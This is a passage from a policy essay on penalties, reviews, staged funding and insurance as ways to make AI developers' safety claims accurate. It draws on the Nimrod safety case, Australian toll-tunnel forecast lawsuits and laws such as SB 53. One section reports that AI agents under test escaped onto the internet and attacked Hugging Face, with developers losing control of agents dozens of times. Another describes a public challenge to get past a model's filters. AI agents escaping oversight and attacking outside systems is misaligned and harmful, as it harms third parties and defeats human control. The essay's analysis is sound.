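Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the policies, the messages and the investigation's findings. Both could be partly true, since the researchers might have broken a rule that was too strict or unclear. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, even when the rules allow it. A written agreement that sets out what staff may discuss with METR, and protects them when they do, would reduce that risk. The agreement OpenAI announced with METR about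 a month after the dismissals will help only if it covers informal conversations as well as official requests.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

The organisation that wants approval usually writes the safety case, as it does with a business case. It therefore has a reason to look for supporting evidence and stop when it has enough.

A business case, however, compares options, while a safety case sets out the argument that one system is safe enough. If a model's risk falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent after safeguards are added, the safety case has to show that 1 per cent is acceptable. It need not show whether the safeguards caused the reduction or whether another measure would have achieved more. A safety case can therefore be sound even if the claimed benefit of the safeguards is exaggerated.

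Britain has required safety cases in several dangerous industries, and its armed forces use them too. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been finished only the year before. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report.

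BAE Systems had prepared the Nimrod safety case for the Ministry of Defence. According to Haddon-Cave, it was full of errors and missed the main dangers. Preparing it, he said, had been the best chance to find design flaws that had been in the aircraft for decades. Most people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as form-filling. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. The review concluded that the company had deliberately not told its customer how much remained unfinished.

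The Ministry of Defence had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved the work without checking it properly. Hiring an outsider was not enough, because nobody made sure that QinetiQ did the job.

Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand and, as far as possible, written by the people who know the system best instead of outside consultants. A regulator could follow both this advice and Flyvbjerg's advice to take appraisal away from promoters, although the two seem to conflict. The developer would write the safety case, and a reviewer the developer had not chosen would decide which claims to test and try to prove them wrong.

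Safety cases can work for AI with that change. The reviewer should also publish how many hazards remain open. Readers with no knowledge of aircraft could have seen the Nimrod's problem from that number. AI developers are less likely than the Nimrod team to be reassured by a 30-year record, but they may make a similar mistake if they reuse one model's safety case for the next.

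## Would penalties and money at risk make safety claims more accurate?

Reviewers can expose an exaggerated claim, but the promoter may lose little when they do. Flyvbjerg therefore wants forecasters and their employers to pay part of any cost overrun or benefit shortfall that results from misrepresentation or bias. He also recommends professional penalties, and occasionally criminal ones, for people who consistently produce deceptive forecasts.

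He also proposes that, where possible, a large project should go ahead only if private financiers will supply at least a third of the capital without a state guarantee. If the state guarantees a loan, taxpayers cover the loss and the lender has little reason to question the forecast. Without a guarantee, banks tend to bring in their own advisers to check the forecast.

Flyvbjerg concedes that private capital is "no panacea", and his Channel Tunnel example shows why. The tunnel's private owner told investors that 10 per cent was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction went 80 per cent over budget, and the investment returned minus 14.5 per cent.

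### The Australian toll tunnels

Investors in Sydney's Lane Cove Tunnel sued two consultancies, Parsons Brinckerhoff and Booz Allen Hamilton, over their traffic forecasts. Forecasters had expected the tunnel, which opened in 2007, to carry roughly 100,000 vehicles a day, but it carried little more than half of that. Its owner went into receivership in 2010. The parties to the lawsuit settled out of court.

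The forecast for Brisbane's Clem7 tunnel was much less accurate. *Aecom sued* (The Construction Index, 2012) reported that the public share offer document cited a forecast by the engineering consultancy AECOM of about 100,000 vehicles a day 18 months after opening. Traffic averaged 24,000 vehicles a day in the first six months of tolls.

More than 1,000 small investors brought a class action, according to Local Transport Today's *AECOM offers settlement to investors in Oz toll road flop* (2016). They alleged misleading and deceptive conduct, including omissions from the offer document. Under Australian law, a forecast can be misleading if its maker had no reasonable grounds for it, so the investors did not have to prove that AECOM did not believe its own forecast. AECOM and the tunnel's owner settled for A$121 million without admitting liability.

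AECOM had already agreed to pay the tunnel's creditors A$280 million, according to InfraPPP World's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road*. The two settlements come to about A$400 million. The tunnel cost about A$3 billion and sold for A$618 million, so the settlements covered roughly a sixth of the difference.

A third case came closer to showing what a forecaster had done wrong. Traffic in Brisbane's Airport Link tunnel was reportedly two-thirds below the forecast by the consultancy Arup. Global Construction Review's *Arup settles Australian lawsuit* reports that Arup's former lead forecaster agreed in court that the model was "totally and utterly absurd". The model had treated the toll road as cheaper for drivers because they paid electronically. Arup settled too, reportedly for more than A$100 million. The forecaster's testimony is strong evidence that the model was bad, but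 it doesn't establish that anyone meant to deceive.

Private investors financed all three tunnels, and having their money at risk did not prevent the high forecasts. Small investors could hardly build their own traffic models, and the people who arrange such deals can earn fees long before any driver pays a toll. Competition between bidders may also have selected for high forecasts, because a consortium that expects more traffic can offer the government better terms. But if three unbiased bidders made forecasts with a standard deviation of 40 per cent, the highest would be only about 34 per cent too high on average. The Clem7 forecast was more than four times the early traffic, so selection alone is unlikely to explain it.

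Flyvbjerg's one-third rule would do little for AI safety because developers already run mostly on private money. Their investors lose money if a product doesn't sell, but may lose nothing if it harms strangers. The rule is also hard to apply to public research. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money for Britain's Alignment Project, but as a contribution rather than a loan, so it has no repayment to lose if the research achieves less than its sponsors hoped.

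### California's ban on false safety statements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly penalises some false or misleading safety claims. It bars developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A false claim about how well a chatbot protects children would usually fall outside the ban.

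Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they are doing so. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The developer can still change the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The law makes an exception for developers who make a false statement in good faith, provided that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer who sincerely believed that a filter worked but had never tested it might fail the reasonableness condition.

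Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which applies only to the larger developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while amending the bill. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. If the state discovered one false statement in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000 per false statement, though bad publicity could cost far more.

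New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general can then seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The complaints against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control, but the company then released three models without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and it had assessed the models under a different policy, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control.

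This kind of promise is unusually easy to check, because anyone can see whether a published document contains the tiers. But whoever makes it could publish all the tiers and still underestimate every risk.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored such tests closely and ran them in secure environments, and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

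The suit's title cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law is attractive partly because the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that anyone intended it to. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December.

Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, quotes OpenAI's reply that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. That may be true, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its safeguards. The case is undecided. If it goes to trial, internal monitoring records could show what OpenAI knew when it made its assurances, evidence that outsiders usually lack.

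### Why an honest forecast is hard to punish

The main American laws differ in what a regulator or plaintiff has to prove.

| Law | What someone must prove | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, outside the good-faith exception | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's unfair competition law | The public was likely to be deceived | Court orders, and up to $2,500 per violation |
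| Federal consumer law | A claim misled customers on something that mattered to them, or lacked reasonable evidence | Usually an order to stop |
| Federal securities fraud rule | A false statement that mattered to investors, made knowingly or recklessly | Fines, or damages for investors' losses |
| Federal law on share offerings | A false or misleading statement of fact in the offer document that mattered to investors | Damages of up to the price of the shares |

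Regulators have mostly won cases about present facts. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, accused Evolv of exaggerating how well the AI scanners it sold to schools could detect weapons while ignoring harmless items. The FTC said the scanners had missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife that a student later used to stab another student, and had set off alarms for laptops. Under the settlement, Evolv had to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but it paid no fine.

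The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 in March 2024 for false claims about AI. One, Delphia, had said it used clients' data in its investment models when it did not. A year later the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. The SEC said contract workers made the purchases by hand. None of these cases involved a claim about how much harm a product would prevent.

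The same distinction matters in construction. Bloomberg Law's *Cuomo Bridge Cost Case Ends in $7.5 Million Investor Settlement* (2022) describes claims that the board of Granite Construction had concealed large cost overruns that already existed. Accounts and emails can reveal a hidden overrun, but they can't show that a ten-year forecast is false.

Suppose a developer tells investors, "We believe this filter will remove 90 per cent of the risk." In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share offerings, the US Supreme Court explained that an opinion like this can lead to liability if the speaker doesn't really believe it. It can also lead to liability if the statement contains a false fact, such as a result from a test that never happened, or leaves out something that undermines it, such as the company's own testers getting past the filter half the time. Otherwise, the developer isn't liable just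 because the filter later fails.

That rule protects forecasters who were unlucky or whose proposals won because of a chance error in their favour, but it also protects many who were too optimistic. A requirement to have reasonable grounds, as in the Clem7 case, can cover careless optimism as well as deception. The FTC similarly expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. This is probably the most practical test for AI safeguards, because a court can examine what evidence a developer had when it made a claim without needing to know the true risk.

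### What share offerings add

Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 put some of its statements under stricter rules. A company is liable for a materially false statement in the registration document for a share offering, even if it made the statement innocently. If one false safety claim had inflated the price of the $81 billion of shares by 5 per cent, investors could seek about $4 billion, some 4,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. Federal law gives listed companies some protection from private lawsuits over their forecasts, but not over forecasts made in an initial public offering.

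These rules protect people who buy shares, not people harmed by a model. The SEC also does not check whether the claims are right. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy. The filing describes Anthropic's purpose as the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, which is too broad to check against results.

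The filing gives far more space to danger, with 90 pages on risk according to the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing's warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Warnings help protect a company from lawsuits, so their length is poor evidence of how dangerous its executives think AI is.

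Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Amodei had stressed such costs the same month when he answered criticism from Calvin, the safety advocate. Investors and safety advocates want to hear different things, so comparing what a company tells each group is a useful check, as with comparing a private budget with a published one. A difference in emphasis would not prove either account false.

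Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposes a second prospectus on the risks to everyone else. He notes that investor prospectuses grew out of the railway manias, when promoters sold shares on extravagant promises. A public version would fill a gap if it set out the expected effect of each safeguard and the evidence for it, but would add little if it only listed everything that could go wrong.

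### Payment by results

Funders can put money at risk without going to court. With staged funding, an applicant receives part of a grant at the start and the rest only after reaching agreed results. For a new safeguard, the second payment could depend on outside testers reproducing the claimed result, and the last on the safeguard still working against new attacks six months later.

The last payment can also reward accuracy. Suppose an applicant honestly expects a safeguard to block *m* per cent of attacks in an agreed test but claims *c* per cent. Each extra point claimed is worth *g* to the applicant, through a better chance of winning the grant. The funder checks the result with probability *v* and, if it checks, deducts *k* times the square of the gap between the claim and the result. The applicant's expected gain is *gc* − *vk*(*c* − *m*)², less an amount for random error that does not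 depend on the claim. The most profitable exaggeration is therefore:

***c* − *m* = *g* ÷ (2*vk*)**

If each extra point is worth £10,000, *k* is £500 and the funder always checks, the applicant gains most by exaggerating by 10 points. Doubling *k* reduces this to 5 points. If *k* stays at £500 but the funder checks only one result in four, the most profitable exaggeration rises to 40 points. Selection produces a shortfall even among honest winners, so the funder should allow for that before deducting anything.

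Staged payments suit exploratory research less well. Researchers who are paid only for success will choose easy goals, so payment should depend on completing a test and publishing the result, even if the method fails.

Prizes need a result that judges can verify. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA planted flaws in widely used software and scored teams on finding and fixing them. In the final, the teams' AI systems found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43, and the winners received $4 million. The judges knew where the flaws were, so they could also count those that every team missed, but they had no way to measure how many real attacks the systems would prevent.

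A prize can also reward people for disproving a claim. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past a new set of filters by making a model answer eight forbidden questions. Four people managed all eight, and the company paid out $55,000. The condition for payment was clear, and the results came within a week. But an attacker who finds a way past the filters and wants to use it has no reason to claim the money.

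An insurer prices a safeguard in advance through the premium, and pays out if an insured loss occurs. Suppose a developer wants $100 million of cover against an accident that has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair annual premium is $2 million. The developer says its safeguard halves the risk, which would cut the premium to $1 million. If the insurer believes the safeguard removes only a quarter of the risk, it will charge $1.5 million. The insurer loses money if it accepts an exaggerated claim, but it could lose the customer if it is too sceptical.

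Insurers can learn from frequent losses such as data breaches, but they have no such record for catastrophes. A catastrophic incident might also be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover, according to an amended version of Anthropic's filing cited in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). After the worst disasters, there may be nobody left to pay or collect. Lawsuits have a milder form of this problem, because a claim can far exceed the defendant's revenue. The case against Arup was for about $1.7 billion, while its Australian business took in about $245 million a year, according to ENR.

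In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggested that courts add punitive damages to smaller cases that showed a risk of uninsurable harm. If a developer's work carried $10 billion of expected uninsurable harm and would probably lead to 100 smaller cases, the developer would pay an extra $100 million in each case. Courts could observe the smaller harm, but they would still have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to set the amount.

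### Do penalties make companies say less?

The main objection to penalties is that companies will promise and disclose less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that developers would find it safest not to discuss catastrophic risk at all.

The lawsuits of 2026 give AI executives some reason to keep quiet about risks, because plaintiffs have cited developers' own warnings in their complaints. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November, and quoted the developers' warnings at length, including Amodei's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that AI will go "really, really badly". In its own complaint, California likewise noted that OpenAI had warned of AI cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

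Penalties can also lead forecasters to leave the business. After Clem7, AECOM reportedly stopped forecasting traffic for Australian toll roads. Such an exit removes one source of bad forecasts, but penalties could also drive out careful firms and leave the work to those with little to lose.

Evidence from studies of company disclosure is mixed, but two studies fit the objection that legal risk makes companies disclose less. *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined 827 companies that shareholders had sued over their disclosures, and found that they tended to provide less information afterwards. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) studied 523 technology and drug companies around the time Congress gave forecasts more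 legal protection in 1995, and found that more of them published forecasts after the change.

But Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, which compared companies that court rulings had made easier or harder to sue with companies the rulings did not affect. Companies published fewer earnings forecasts when the threat of lawsuits fell and more when it rose, especially forecasts of bad news. This is likely because shareholders can sue a company for hiding a problem as well as for making a false promise, so warning them early helps protect the company.

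These studies are about earnings, which every listed company eventually has to report. A developer that stays silent about a safeguard may never have to publish how well it worked. Penalties for false statements are therefore more likely to produce silence about AI safety than about profits, unless the law also requires disclosure.

SB 53 does this in part. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and the results, when they release a new model. If they redact anything, they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full version for five years, which preserves evidence of what they knew. But developers write their own frameworks, so the easiest way to comply is to promise little. For example, OpenAI would have been harder to accuse if it had never mentioned risk tiers.

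A smaller promise is an improvement if it is closer to what the safeguard achieves, but the public is worse off when a company replaces a figure with a vague assurance. Lawmakers could limit such vagueness by requiring developers to state in advance how they expect each major safeguard to perform in a named test, and by penalising them for concealing or inventing results but not for an honest forecast that turns out wrong.
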